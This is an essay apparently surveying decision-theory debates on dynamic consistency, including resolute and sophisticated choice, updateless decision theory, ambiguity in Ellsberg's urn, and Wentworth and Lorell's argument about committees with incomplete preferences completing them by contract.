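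The difference matters in Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A donor will give you a million dollars if you form the plan today to drink a toxin tomorrow that would make you ill for a day or two. A sophisticated chooser can't form the plan, because she knows she will have no reason to drink tomorrow. The donor won't believe a naive chooser. Only the resolute chooser gets the money, but she is rewarded for the kind of agent she is, not for the quality of the plan she carries out. A pragmatist will count the reward in favour of resoluteness, while a critic will reply that being paid to believe resolute choice is rational would not make the belief true.

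Even if we accept success as the test, we need to know whose preferences to measure it by. At the start, the addict ranks trying the drug and stopping as the best plan, but at n1 she ranks stopping below continuing. Verbeek reports that McClennen would call an outcome best only if the earlier and later selves can agree that it is. This claim is much narrower than the one people usually attribute to him, and it gives him no argument that the addict should be resolute.

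Verbeek thinks she should be sophisticated, partly because she is unlikely to have the willpower to stop. This is a doubt about feasibility rather than separability, since an agent can reject separability and still know that she will go on taking the drug. He adds that most addicts later deplore their addiction, so by abstaining she also protects interests she will recognise in hindsight.

In another of Verbeek's cases, which he takes from Gauthier, even naive choice does better than the alternatives. A boy called Mark finds girls repellent but has noticed that slightly older boys do not. He could try to avoid the same change by enrolling in an all-male military boarding school, which he would hate, or he could resolve to keep away from girls whatever he later feels. Verbeek thinks Mark should do neither and let his tastes change, because his present preference is ill-informed, or at least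 because there is nothing wrong with values that change as one grows up.

These cases involve agents whose tastes for outcomes change, and we judge them by asking which taste deserves more weight. The agent in the rich tree, by contrast, prefers more money to less at every node. Her earlier and later selves disagree about whether to take A or B, but they agree that $1 million is better than $999,000. So the pragmatic argument is more convincing as a reason not to pay to be bound than as a reason to carry out whatever plan looked best at the start.

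### A compromise among selves

McClennen sometimes describes resoluteness as cooperation between an agent's present and future selves. Jaffray takes this idea literally and asks how to compute the result. The simplest arrangement is for the first self to compare every possible plan and impose one on the later selves. But the number of plans quickly becomes unmanageable as the decision tree grows, and the later selves may not obey. Solving the tree backwards is much faster, but it may miss the best plan if each self's choice depends on other parts of the tree.

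His solution is to use backward induction on an easier problem first.

1. Give each event a positive weight, as if the weights were probabilities, and find the plan with the highest weighted sum of gains. Backward induction works for sums of this kind. The resulting plan can't be dominated, because a plan that dominated it would have a higher sum.
2. Repeat this with other sets of weights to get a list of undominated plans, and discard every move that appears in none of them.
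3. At the last choice nodes, let each self choose the continuation she likes best from those that remain, and record which listed plan it belongs to.
4. Move back one step. The self at this node chooses, by her own criterion, among the listed plans that the later selves' choices came from. Continue until the first node.

The third step needs the record because selves who choose separately can combine moves from different plans. Jaffray constructs a tree in which every move belongs to some undominated plan, but the selves' moves together form a plan that pays less than another whatever happens. Removing bad moves stops money pumps and payments to avoid information, but it does not prevent the selves from forming a dominated plan in this way.

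He answers the worry about feasibility by arguing that the selves share some interests and can't hide their intentions from one another. He allows for limits to their goodwill in a second version of the procedure, where each self accepts a continuation only if it is at most a fixed amount worse than the best one she could enforce. If no plan is acceptable to every self, cooperation fails.

On the rich tree with the $1,000 offer, the second step of the basic procedure removes paying to be bound, because that option is dominated. A and B both survive, since neither pays more in every event. The later self picks B, and the first self has to go along with it. The first self has saved her $1,000, but she holds a lottery worth 0.9901 when she would rather have paid and got one worth 0.999. Jaffray's compromise therefore guarantees less than McClennen claims for resolute choice. The first self can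 get A only if she can dictate the later self's choice, and the later self then has to give up an option worth 1.653 to her for one worth 1.

### Choosing as if before any observation

A related idea, updateless decision theory, developed separately on LessWrong from 2009. An updateless agent chooses a policy, which specifies what to do after each observation it might make. It ranks policies as it would have before observing anything, then follows the best one. If it uses the squaring rule, then after a white ball it takes A in the rich tree and B in the poor one, as the resolute chooser does.

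The main difference is that the updateless agent does not need to have made a plan. Suppose someone wakes up to find she has just drawn a white ball. A resolute chooser has no earlier resolution to keep, so she may treat her choice as a new problem. An updateless agent works out which plan she would have chosen before the draw and follows it. This avoids the question of why a past decision should bind her, but it makes Hammond's worry about where the tree begins more pressing, because she has to reason as if she had not yet observed anything.

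In a 2022 comment that *On The Independence Axiom* quotes, Scott Garrabrant, a researcher in this tradition, called the concept of expected utility maximisation a mistake. Every argument for it that he knew of assumes that once an agent has learned how something turned out, the ways it might have turned out instead no longer matter to her, but they still matter to an updateless agent.

This assumption is separability applied to chance events, and the derivation of independence from McClennen's conditions fails without it. An updateless agent need not violate independence, however. If she ranks policies by expected utility, she makes the same choice after a white ball as an ordinary expected utility maximiser, because the orange prize adds the same amount to the value of every policy. The two agents choose differently only when what happens in one branch depends on what the agent would do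 in another, or when the reward depends on the policy itself, as in the toxin puzzle.

The theory's history fits this more modest reading. Wei Dai, who first wrote it up, says in the same discussion that he developed it partly because he noticed that uncertainty about one's own place in the world does not satisfy independence. He nevertheless used expected utility for uncertainty about mathematics, as a placeholder until someone found the right method, and he thinks the problem is still open.

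Benja Fallenstein's 2012 defence of expected utility, which *On The Independence Axiom* also discusses, begins with a "genie" that surveys every plan covering all possible situations and selects one. This agent looks thoroughly updateless, but Fallenstein argues that its preferences should still satisfy independence, and that if we care whether someone tossed a coin, we should include the toss in the outcome. Choosing whole plans in advance is therefore compatible with accepting or rejecting independence. It also doesn't settle whether the ranking of plans has to be complete, since the genie needs only a plan that it ranks below no other.

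## The Ellsberg urn with news halfway

In 1961, the American analyst Daniel Ellsberg described choices in which an agent knows only some of the probabilities, unlike in Allais's lotteries, where she knows them all. An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in a proportion she doesn't know. She chooses between bets that pay $10 if one ball drawn from the urn has a winning colour.

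Ambiguity is uncertainty in which the agent does not know the probabilities. An ambiguity-averse agent prefers bets whose chances she knows. One common model of her preferences is Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler's maxmin expected utility. She considers every probability distribution that might be correct and judges each bet by its lowest expected utility across them. If her utility is proportional to money, she ranks Ellsberg's bets by their lowest chance of winning.

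| Bet | Winning balls | Worst chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 30 | 1/3 |
| Black | 0 to 60 | 0 |
| Red or yellow | 30 to 90 | 1/3 |
| Black or yellow | 60 | 2/3 |

She therefore prefers red to black, but prefers black-or-yellow to red-or-yellow. The two choices differ only in what a yellow ball pays. Whichever bet she takes, it pays nothing in the first choice and $10 in the second. Her preferences violate the sure-thing principle, and no single set of probabilities could produce them, because the first preference requires red to be more likely than black and the second requires the reverse.

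### What the news changes

Suppose that before she chooses between red and black, someone looks at the ball and tells her whether it is yellow. If yellow pays nothing, she plans to take red. If yellow pays $10, she plans to take black, because that plan gives her the black-or-yellow bet.

She learns that the ball is not yellow. For each possible number n of black balls, Bayes' rule gives:

P(red | not yellow) = 30/(30 + n)

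P(black | not yellow) = n/(30 + n)

If there are no black balls, the ball is certainly red. If there are 60, it has a 1/3 chance of being red and a 2/3 chance of being black. The worst-case chance of winning is therefore 1/3 for a bet on red and 0 for a bet on black, so she prefers red whatever yellow would have paid. This matches her plan when yellow pays nothing and reverses it when yellow pays $10.

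Before the news, she knew the exact chance of drawing black or yellow because one fewer black ball meant one more yellow ball. Once she learns the ball is not yellow, her chance of winning a bet on black depends on the number of black balls, which she doesn't know.

Siniscalchi says in *Two out of three ain't bad* that a theory can have any two of three properties: room for every attitude to ambiguity, separability and dynamic consistency. It can have all three only in limited form.

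### Planning around the reversal

In *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) argue that such problems should make people give up Ellsberg's choices. They use Gilboa's test of whether someone would still be content with her choices after hearing them analysed. A naive chooser does badly on it. Suppose she can have the red-or-yellow bet for free or pay ten cents to enter the tree in which yellow pays $10. She pays, intending to take black, but takes red when she learns that the ball is not yellow. She ends up ten cents worse off than if she had taken the free bet, whatever the colour of the ball.

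Siniscalchi agrees that naive choice is irrational and recommends Strotz's consistent planning instead. The agent foresees that she would take red after the news. If she can, she chooses black-or-yellow before hearing it, because that bet is worth $6.67 to her in the worst case, against $3.33 for red-or-yellow. She would pay up to $3.33 to avoid the news. Al-Najjar and Weinstein compare her to a statistician who chooses not to look at some of the available data.

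Siniscalchi replies that if the agent hears the news, she must also choose by the preferences she will have afterwards, so she is weighing information against the ability to commit. Similarly, someone who dislikes risk may still prefer an even chance of $10 to a sure $2 because the average is higher. To find out whether the agent dislikes information itself, we would have to let her commit to a plan both with and without the news. If her preferences are complete and transitive, the news could then never make her worse off, because she could commit to ignoring it.

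In the original problem, the news has no value even with commitment, because the same bets are available without it. Siniscalchi changes the problem so that the news would be useful to an agent who could commit. Without the news, the agent can bet only on red-or-yellow or on black. With it, she chooses between red and black if the ball is not yellow, and between $10 and nothing if it is. If she could commit, she would use the news to get black-or-yellow, which has a worst-case probability of winning of 2/3. Since she can't, she ends up with red-or-yellow, which she could have had without the news, so the news is worth nothing to her.

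Al-Najjar and Weinstein accept that addicts may bind themselves, since nobody can reason away a craving. They think ambiguity aversion is different because it comes from a mental model that the agent is free to change. Siniscalchi answers that the agent can discard a model she dislikes, and that theorists should give her time to do so before studying her preferences. If she still prefers red after the news, someone who tells her to be consistent is expressing their own taste.

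This is a fair reply to the charge that she is confused, but McClennen's complaint about sophisticated choice still applies. If she pays $1 to choose before the news, she gets black-or-yellow minus $1, while waiting and then taking black would give her the same bet for free. Siniscalchi holds that sophistication, unlike naivety, does not lead to dominated choices, but this is true only if we leave out plans she would not carry out.

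### Updating to fit the plan

The economists Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff keep dynamic consistency by letting how the agent updates depend on her plan and the other plans available to her. In the tree where yellow pays $10, under one version of their rule, she discards every possible urn with fewer than 15 black balls. The worst remaining chance of black is 15 in 45, or 1/3, and the worst chance of red is still 30 in 90, also 1/3, so she is willing to take black as planned. If yellow pays nothing, she discards no urns and takes red.

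Under the rule, she has no reason to abandon her plan, but she is indifferent between keeping it and switching to red. As with Kay and her holidays, this consistency is weaker than the kind that requires black to be the only acceptable choice.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that the agent lets irrelevant past costs affect her choices. Suppose she can pay $3 at the start to make yellow pay $10 instead of nothing. Paying and then taking black is worth $6.67 − $3 = $3.67, while keeping her money and taking red is worth $3.33. She therefore pays, and takes black if the ball is not yellow. At a price of $4, she would have refused and taken red. But when she chooses a colour, she has heard the same news and faces the same $10 prize in both cases, and any money she paid is gone whichever colour she picks.

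Siniscalchi thinks the price is a distraction. If it were zero, the decision maker would still take black at the node after accepting the deal and red at the node after refusing it. The price only affects which of these nodes she reaches. Her choice there depends on what a yellow ball would have paid, and the rule, like Machina's, is designed to take this into account.

He also has an objection of his own. Suppose the agent knows that at most 31 of the 90 balls are black, with 30 red as before. If yellow pays $10, black-or-yellow still wins on 60 balls, while red-or-yellow might win on only 59, so she plans to bet on black. To keep to this plan after learning that the ball is not yellow, she has to discard every urn with fewer than 30 black balls. She then thinks the chance of black is between 0.5 and 0.508, so almost no ambiguity remains. If yellow pays nothing, she discards no urns and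 thinks the chance is anywhere between 0 and 0.508. Yet she knows just as much about the ball in both cases, and ambiguity is usually supposed to depend on what someone knows.

She could avoid discarding urns by following Machina's rule. In the original problem, she would still compare the whole bets after the news, 2/3 against 1/3, and would strictly prefer black. But anyone who inferred her beliefs from her bets would conclude that she thinks black is more likely than red if yellow would have paid, and less likely if not. Siniscalchi notes that this problem doesn't arise when the probabilities are known, as in Raiffa's urn. Even someone who accepts Machina's defence of Allais's pattern could therefore insist on separability here.

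### Choosing probabilities to fit the tree

The economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider instead restrict which sets of probabilities the agent may start with. Hill (2020) explains in *Dynamic consistency and ambiguity* that the set must be "rectangular". To build a rectangular set for this tree, we choose one range for the chance of yellow and another for the chance that a non-yellow ball is red, and allow every combination of values from the two ranges.

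This guarantees consistency. If y is the chance of yellow, a plan in the tree where yellow pays $10 is worth the lowest value, over all allowed y, of:

10y + (1 − y) × (worst value after "not yellow")

The bet with the better worst case after the news is therefore also the better plan before it. This also holds when yellow pays nothing, so the prize for yellow can't reverse her preference between red and black.

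The agent's original set is not rectangular, because the two chances are linked. If the chance of yellow is 2/3, the urn has no black balls, so any other ball must be red. To make the set rectangular, we have to allow every combination of the two chances, including an urn with 60 yellow balls, 20 black and only 10 red, although she knows that 30 are red. The lowest chance of winning with black-or-yellow is now 0, while with red-or-yellow it is still 1/3. She therefore plans to take red and does so, which makes her consistent, but she has given up one of Ellsberg's two preferences.

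Choosing a smaller set doesn't help. If she keeps the chance of red at exactly 1/3 in every combination, a rectangular set can contain only one value for the chance of yellow, and the ambiguity disappears. No rectangular set for this tree produces both of Ellsberg's preferences. Hill quotes Epstein and Schneider's conclusion about the example, that "in some settings, ambiguity may render dynamic consistency problematic."

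The set must also suit the news she expects. If she were going to learn whether the ball is black, she would need a different set for the same urn. Siniscalchi nevertheless describes this as the most popular approach in applications. One practical advantage is that the agent can solve her decision tree backwards and will not later disagree with her plan.

### Which news did she expect?

Hill questions whether the tree shows the situation as the agent sees it. His example is an investor in a company that is testing a drug. The drug has a 1/3 chance of performing regularly, and she doesn't know how the remaining 2/3 divides between good and bad performance. Regular, good and bad performance correspond to red, black and yellow. The usual argument assumes that she expects to learn only whether the performance is bad. But the company might publish the full results, or say nothing.

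Hill therefore tests dynamic consistency only against the contingencies the agent has in mind. If the agent expects to find one bet at least as good as another in all of them, and better in at least one, she must prefer it now. Suppose she thinks she has a 2/3 chance of hearing nothing, a chance between 1/12 and 1/6 of hearing "yellow", and the remaining chance of hearing "not yellow". When yellow pays $10, she would prefer the bet on black if she heard nothing and the bet on red if she heard "not yellow". Since these preferences conflict, Hill's condition lets her prefer either bet now.

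On Hill's figures, her worst chance of winning is now about 0.53 for black-or-yellow and 0.39 for red-or-yellow. It is 0.28 for red alone and 0 for black alone. She has both of Ellsberg's preferences and still satisfies separability, because her preferences after each message do not depend on the messages she didn't get. She can plan to take red if she hears "not yellow" and black if she hears nothing, and she would carry out that plan.

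Hill proves that if the agent knows she will hear only whether the ball is yellow, his condition requires a rectangular set. He concludes that an agent who has Ellsberg's preferences and satisfies the condition cannot believe she is in that decision tree, and that a theorist who finds her inconsistent may have drawn the wrong tree.

Hill applies the same idea to free information. Agreeing to hear whether the ball is yellow changes what the agent expects to learn, and so may change her present beliefs, much as buying insurance may change someone's chance of having an accident. So we should judge each option by the beliefs she would have after choosing it. Hill shows that she then refuses information only if it would replace other information she was expecting. For example, an investor who expects to learn whether the drug's performance is regular may refuse to learn whether it is bad if she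 thinks she would then not be told whether it is regular.

This argument is more convincing for the investor than for the urn. The investor may learn something about a drug from the company's decision about what to publish, but agreeing to hear about yellow can't change how many balls are red. If the organiser announces exactly what news the agent will get, she must either doubt that there are 30 red balls or settle on a single probability for yellow. Hill's argument shows that we can't infer inconsistency from Ellsberg's choices alone, but it doesn't explain how an agent who understands this tree could keep both choices.

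Of the four responses, only Hanany and Klibanoff's makes preferences path-dependent. After their agent learns that the ball is not yellow, her preference between red and black depends on her earlier plan and on what a yellow ball would have paid. Siniscalchi's agent considers only what can still happen. Under the other two approaches, the agent's initial beliefs may depend on the news she expects, but once she has heard it, the branches that were ruled out don't affect her preferences.

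All four assume that the agent can rank every pair of bets. Al-Najjar and Weinstein leave aside the economist Truman Bewley's approach to ambiguity, which allows incomplete preferences. Suppose the agent prefers one bet to another only if it is more likely to win for every possible number of black balls. Red is better than black if there are fewer than 30 black balls and worse if there are more, so she ranks neither above the other. The same is true of red-or-yellow and black-or-yellow, and hearing "not yellow" changes neither comparison. So she never has a reason to abandon her plan, and she satisfies separability. But she no longer prefers red to black, so this approach doesn't reproduce Ellsberg's choices either.

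### A test with cards

Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues (2020), in *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism under Ambiguity*, tested which principle ambiguity-averse people give up. Their 157 subjects, at Erasmus University Rotterdam, first bet on the colour of a card drawn from a bag of 100, winning €10 if they guessed correctly and nothing otherwise. The bag held 33 red cards and 67 blue or yellow ones, in a mix that another participant had secretly chosen. The subjects then chose between bets on two colours. The experimenters classed 51 people as ambiguity-averse because they chose red in the first bet and blue-or-yellow in the second. They classed another 66 as ambiguity-neutral. Red had a slightly lower average chance of winning than blue or yellow alone, so choosing it reduced expected winnings by about five cents.

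A second bag held 200 numbered cards. The odd and even cards had the same mix of colours, with 33 red and 67 blue or yellow in each half. Subjects chose one colour to bet on if the card drawn was odd and one if it was even. Someone who chose blue for odd and yellow for even would win on 67 of the 200 cards, however the 67 in each half were split between blue and yellow. Someone who chose red for both would win on only 66.

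The experimenters then revealed whether the card was odd or even and let people choose again. Someone who now bet on blue no longer had a bet on yellow to make up for a shortage of blue cards. People were dynamically consistent if they kept the colour they had chosen for that half of the bag. They satisfied separability if they chose as they had from the first bag, although the experimenters also allowed switches between blue and yellow.

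Of the ambiguity-averse subjects, 47% violated dynamic consistency and 26% violated separability, a difference fairly unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.04). Among ambiguity-neutral subjects, 21% violated each principle. The pattern was clearest among the ambiguity-averse people who had combined blue and yellow. After the news, 77% of them switched to red, as separability predicts, and 18% kept their original colour, but this group had only about 22 people.

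The overall figures probably overstate how consistent ambiguity-averse people were. Nineteen of them satisfied both principles, but 18 of these had chosen red for both halves of the bag, and so had no reason to switch. Bleichrodt and colleagues suspect that these people found red simpler and didn't think it worth working out how to gain five cents. If such choices aren't counted as evidence of consistency, only 17.6% of ambiguity-averse subjects were dynamically consistent. An earlier experiment by Dominiak and colleagues, in which people only imagined receiving the news, found 14.5%.

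As in the experiments with known probabilities, people gave up their plans more readily than separability. The comparison assumes that subjects regarded the two bags as equivalent, although different participants had chosen the mixes. The low stakes are another weakness, but if subjects had not cared, their choices should have looked random, and the experimenters found no sign of this.

Bleichrodt and colleagues conclude that theories meant to describe ambiguity-averse behaviour should drop dynamic consistency. This counts against Hanany and Klibanoff's rule as a description of what people do, but it doesn't show that people plan around their reversals in the way Siniscalchi recommends. Nobody had told the subjects that they would receive news and choose again, so even a sophisticated chooser could not have planned for this. Those who switched to red may not have been inconsistent by Hill's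 definition, because learning whether the card was odd or even was not a contingency they had in mind when they first chose.

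## A committee that keeps whatever pizza it has

All the agents who bet on Ellsberg's urn, except Bewley's, could rank every pair of bets. In *Why Subagents?* (2019), the AI researcher John Wentworth describes an agent that cannot rank a pepperoni pizza against a mushroom one. It prefers any topping to plain cheese, and it prefers both toppings together to either alone. But it won't trade a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, or a mushroom pizza for a pepperoni one.

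No utility function over toppings fits this behaviour. If either pepperoni or mushroom had higher utility, the agent would trade the other for it. If they had equal utility, the agent wouldn't mind swapping them back and forth for free. We can still number the pizzas so that the agent never prefers one with a lower number, such as cheese at 0, pepperoni at 1, mushroom at 2 and both toppings at 3. Wentworth calls this a weak utility function. Switching the numbers for pepperoni and mushroom would work just as well, but either numbering implies a trade that the agent would turn down.

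### A veto for each member

Wentworth explains the refusals by treating the agent as a committee whose members each hold a veto. One member cares only about having pepperoni, and the other only about having mushrooms. Adding either topping to a cheese pizza pleases one member and makes no difference to the other, so they agree to it. Swapping pepperoni for mushrooms would take away the first member's topping, so she vetoes it, and the second member vetoes the reverse.

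This committee accepts a trade only if no member ends up worse off, so after any number of trades every member is at least as well off as at the start. It therefore can't end up with its original pizza and a dollar less, because that would leave every member worse off.

A committee of this kind can reproduce any preferences without cycles over a finite number of options. The order dimension of the preferences is the smallest number of members the committee needs. One member is enough for a complete ranking. Kay cannot rank a painting course against a beach holiday of six or seven days, so a committee with Kay's preferences needs two members. One puts the course above both holidays and the other puts it below both, so they agree only that seven days are better than six.

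Like the owner of the painting, the pizza committee depends on the past only through what it now holds, so it satisfies separability.

### Two New Yorks

Other preferences depend on a past that has left no visible trace. Wentworth imagines preferring New York to Boston after coming from Washington DC, but Boston to New York after coming from Philadelphia. These preferences conflict only if New York counts as a single state, so he splits it into "New York, reached from DC" and "New York, reached from Philadelphia". We can split states this way wherever the route matters. The resulting augmented states are like the histories that Hammond counts as consequences. Wentworth calls the added information hidden state, because an observer who sees only the city would miss it.

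Wentworth argues that the traveller cannot have a preference between New York reached from DC and New York reached from Philadelphia, because she cannot go directly from one to the other. He concludes that a theory of path-dependent preferences has to allow for such gaps. But whether there is a gap depends on how we describe Boston. If Boston is a single state, she ranks New York reached from DC above Boston, and Boston above New York reached from Philadelphia, so by transitivity she has a complete ranking of all three.

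If we split Boston too, her preferences form two unconnected pairs. The gaps between the pairs don't affect what she does, since someone who came from DC can't choose to have come from Philadelphia. We could rank both DC states above both Philadelphia states, or the other way round, and predict the same choices. The traveller therefore needs only one complete ranking of histories, not a committee. The gap between pepperoni and mushroom does affect behaviour, because someone can offer the agent that swap and watch it refuse.

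### Alice, Bob and the market

Wentworth came to the subject by asking what utility function the world's financial markets have. A market is hard to exploit, but he argues that in general it has no utility function, because its choices depend on a hidden state, which is how wealth has come to be distributed among the traders. Suppose a market consists of Alice, who mostly wants peppers, and Bob, who mostly wants mushrooms. If Alice owns nearly everything, the market will readily give up a mushroom for a pepper, but if Bob does, it won't, even if the total stock of each good is the same.

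Nate Soares, another AI researcher, objected that the market should rank allocations (who owns what) instead of totals. Wentworth answered that the gaps would remain. Suppose one deal takes a pepper from Alice and gives Bob two mushrooms, and another takes two mushrooms from Bob and gives Alice three peppers. Alice would veto the first and Bob the second.

Soares replied that competent traders would accept both deals. Alice would then have gained two peppers and Bob would be back where he started, so she could give him one and leave them each a pepper better off. Soares thought they could both benefit even without side payments. If they are equally likely to face a deal that gives Alice $1 million and costs Bob $1, or the same deal with the names reversed, they can agree beforehand to accept whichever one they are offered.

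### Signing away the vetoes

Soares's objection changed Wentworth's mind. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth and David Lorell argue that a committee with incomplete preferences can usually do better by its own members' standards if it completes them. They use themselves as the committee, with these utilities:

| Pizza | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
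| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they disagree about how anchovy compares with either. In a simplified version of the original example, they hold mushroom half the time and someone offers them anchovy. The other half of the time, they hold anchovy and someone offers them pepperoni. John vetoes the first swap and David vetoes the second, so they eat mushroom half the time and anchovy the other half. David's average utility is (1 + 3)/2 = 2, and John's is (2 + 1)/2 = 1.5.

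Now suppose that David and John sign a contract giving up these vetoes before they know which pizza they will hold. They then eat anchovy half the time, as before, and pepperoni instead of mushroom the other half. David averages (3 + 2)/2 = 2.5 and John averages (1 + 3)/2 = 2.

John is better off only on average, because the contract leaves him with anchovy, which he likes less, whenever the committee starts with mushroom. This improvement is weaker than the one McClennen's resolute chooser gets by not paying to be bound, which makes her better off whatever happens.

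Under the contract, the committee ranks sausage first, then pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese. Adding David's and John's utilities gives the same order, since pepperoni scores 5, anchovy 4 and mushroom 3. In the comments on *Why Not Subagents?*, one reader connects this to a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. If the members and the committee all maximise expected utility, the committee's utility function must be a weighted sum of the members'. The theorem does not fix the weights, so John's utility could get all the weight and David's none, in which case the committee would always do what John wants.

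Inferring from the group to its members is less safe. *Agents which are EU-maximizing as a group are not EU-maximizing individually* discusses members who cannot confer and who each apply the same algorithm. To maximise the group's utility, they generally have to consider the whole distribution of outcomes instead of weighting utilities by probabilities.

### When one offer is more common

A contract that removes both vetoes completely does not always help both members. Suppose that a quarter of the time they have mushroom and can swap it for anchovy, and the rest of the time they have anchovy and can swap it for pepperoni. Removing the vetoes raises John's average from 1.25 to 2.5 but lowers David's from 2.5 to 2.25, so David refuses to sign.

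Wentworth and Lorell solve this by randomising once, when the members sign. John gives up his veto for certain, and David gives his up with probability 1/3. The committee then eats anchovy three quarters of the time, as it did before, and pepperoni the remaining quarter. David now averages 2.75 and John 1.5, so both gain.

The general argument applies to any system with what Wentworth and Lorell call strongly incomplete preferences. The system prefers some option B to another option A, but has no preference between a third option C and either of them. Mushroom, pepperoni and anchovy fit this pattern, and so do Kay's two holidays and her course. We add a preference for C over A with one probability and a preference for B over C with another. The first makes C more common and the second makes it less common, so we can choose the two probabilities to leave its frequency unchanged. The only change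 is that the system sometimes ends up with B when it would have had A. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that this might also change how often the system ends up with other options, if it would have gone on to trade A or B for something else.

The second half of the argument covers systems whose preferences are not strongly incomplete. If such a system has no preference between x and y, or between y and z, it has none between x and z. Otherwise y would be unranked against two options that the system ranks against each other, which is strong incompleteness. We can therefore sort the options into groups so that the system has no preferences within a group. For any two groups, it prefers every option in one to every option in the other, so we can number the groups from worst to best and use the numbers as utilities.

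Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a system will have a reason to keep completing its preferences until a utility function fits them. The system may still refuse some trades, but a small improvement to either option will then settle the choice, so these refusals behave like ties rather than like Kay's gap.

A commenter noticed that the randomised contract can still miss an opportunity. Suppose the committee with the 1/3 probability holds mushroom and is offered anchovy, then pepperoni. John allows the first trade, but two times in three David has kept his veto and blocks the second. They finish with anchovy when they could have had pepperoni, which both prefer to the mushroom they started with. Wentworth replied that the contract need not be the best one available. His argument requires only that every strongly incomplete system can be improved in some way, so a system that cannot be improved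 is not strongly incomplete.

Earlier work in economics suggests that a single utility function may be harder to reach than this implies. Zeckhauser studied groups, such as oil-drilling consortia, that choose among monetary risks, decide how to share the proceeds, and need everyone's consent to leave the status quo. If the members agree on the probabilities and have utility functions of the same shape, from a standard family, the group's efficient choices fit one utility function however the members share the money. Any other group, starting from almost any status quo, will accept some gambles between lotteries even though it would reject each lottery on its own. An expected utility maximiser never does this, because if two lotteries are both worse than the status quo, so is a coin toss between them. To behave like a single maximiser, such a group would have to fix the weight of each member's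 interests permanently, instead of letting everyone compare each new proposal with the current status quo.

### Different forecasts

David and John's contract assumes that they expect the same offers. Suppose John thinks that three quarters of their opportunities will be to swap mushroom for anchovy, which he dislikes, while David thinks that three quarters will be to swap anchovy for pepperoni, which he dislikes. Let p be the probability that John gives up his veto and q the probability that David gives up his. John expects to gain only if

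¼ × 2q > ¾ × 1p, so that q > 1.5p

David expects to gain only if

¼ × 2p > ¾ × 1q, so that q < 0.67p

No contract of this form satisfies both. Wentworth and Lorell point out that people with different forecasts can also bet or insure each other. David thinks offers of anchovy for mushroom will be rare, so he could promise John some compensation each time one arrives and expect to pay it rarely. John could make a similar promise about pepperoni. This might rescue the contract, but they would need something besides pizza to pay with.

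Even members who share forecasts may not be able to complete their preferences. One commenter doubted that they always could, because contracts can be expensive and private information can prevent bargainers from making trades that would benefit both. Another asked what happens if the members dislike negotiating the deal or settling it by lottery. They might then prefer to leave their preferences incomplete.

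Wentworth and Lorell challenge economists who deny that most real markets have a representative agent, meaning a single utility maximiser whose choices summarise the market's. They argue that if those economists are right, traders are missing gains, and a third party could earn a share of them by arranging the contracts. It is unclear how strong the economists' evidence is. A commenter who had reviewed the economic literature found one paper that ruled out utility functions of a restricted form for markets, but none that ruled them out in general. He also thought that economists usually use "representative agent" to mean an average household, which is a separate matter from whether a market has a complete ranking.

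### Who makes John keep his word?

When the committee holds mushroom and someone offers anchovy, John would like his veto back. He signed because the committee might have held anchovy instead, and he now knows that it doesn't. He may keep his word to preserve the arrangement if he and David will face many more offers, but he has no such reason if this is the last one.

John is in the same position as the agent who has drawn a white ball in the rich tree. He can carry out the contract if he is resolute, if he still counts what might have happened, or if something prevents him from breaking it. The third is Strotz's precommitment, which changes the tree. Wentworth and Lorell mostly rely on this, since they write about agents that contract, precommit or modify themselves. So the committee can get a fixed ranking of pizzas, but only by binding members who would otherwise reverse their choice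 once they know which pizza they have.

This matters when a trade is final. In an exchange in the same comments, a reader called Xuan accepted the argument for trades that people can reverse and will have many chances to make, but not for matters of life and death. Suppose John prefers freedom to prison and prison to death, whether or not David is alive. Under the pizza contract, they would move from "John in prison, David dead" to "John dead, David alive", and then to "John free, David dead". Each man would gain on average if both moves were possible, but nobody can bring John or David back to life.

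Another commenter replied that irreversibility just means certain offers have zero probability. Wentworth agreed that his argument weakens in this case. If an offer will never come, a preference about it makes no difference, so the system is indifferent between adding that preference and leaving the gap.

Xuan then described a case in which the offer might well come. John and David are slowly dying on a desert island, and a boat may arrive with room for one. Neither would agree that only the other should be saved, so Xuan expected bargaining to break down and one of them to kill the other. They would do better to toss a coin for the place, as Machina's mother does with the treat. The mother is there to give the treat to the winner, but John and David would have to rely on the loser to keep his word and not fight for the place.

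### Long-sighted signers, short-sighted traders

The members of the pizza committee look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. At each offer they compare only the two pizzas in front of them. Wentworth and Lorell admit that this is odd and suggest two ways to make sense of it. A designer, or a process such as evolution, might look ahead on behalf of an agent that does not. Alternatively, the members could look ahead at every stage and judge each pizza partly by what they could later swap it for. If many vegetarians are offering sausage for mushroom, mushroom becomes valuable even to people who don't want to eat it. Its value falls as time runs out, or when news arrives that there are fewer vegetarians than expected. The members would therefore have to commit to a policy for responding to such changes instead of a fixed ranking of toppings.

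Elliott Thornley had already criticised the veto rule in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), pointing out that an agent that trades only for what it strictly prefers may keep A when it could have traded A for B and then B for an improved version of A. He therefore agrees with Wentworth and Lorell that the veto rule can make an agent miss improvements, but he denies that the remedy is to complete the agent's preferences.

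His reply presents them with a dilemma. If the agent looks ahead, it can see that accepting anchovy will lead to an offer of pepperoni, and it can accept both trades by following a rule that avoids such losses while leaving its preferences incomplete. If it doesn't look ahead, it never notices that it missed pepperoni, so the loss gives it no motive to change. Either way, the agent has no reason of its own to fill the gap in its preferences. At most, a far-sighted designer has a reason to fill it for a short-sighted agent.

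Wentworth answered that an agent that looks ahead may still not know which offers will come. When David and John are offered anchovy in exchange for their mushroom pizza, they can't be sure that anyone will later offer pepperoni. Wentworth suspected that Thornley's solution worked only because the examples used small decision trees, all of which the agent knew. Thornley replied that the agent can treat accepting anchovy as a lottery that ends in either pepperoni or anchovy. If it prefers this lottery to mushroom, it accepts. If it has no preference between them, Thornley thinks keeping the mushroom is not a mistake.

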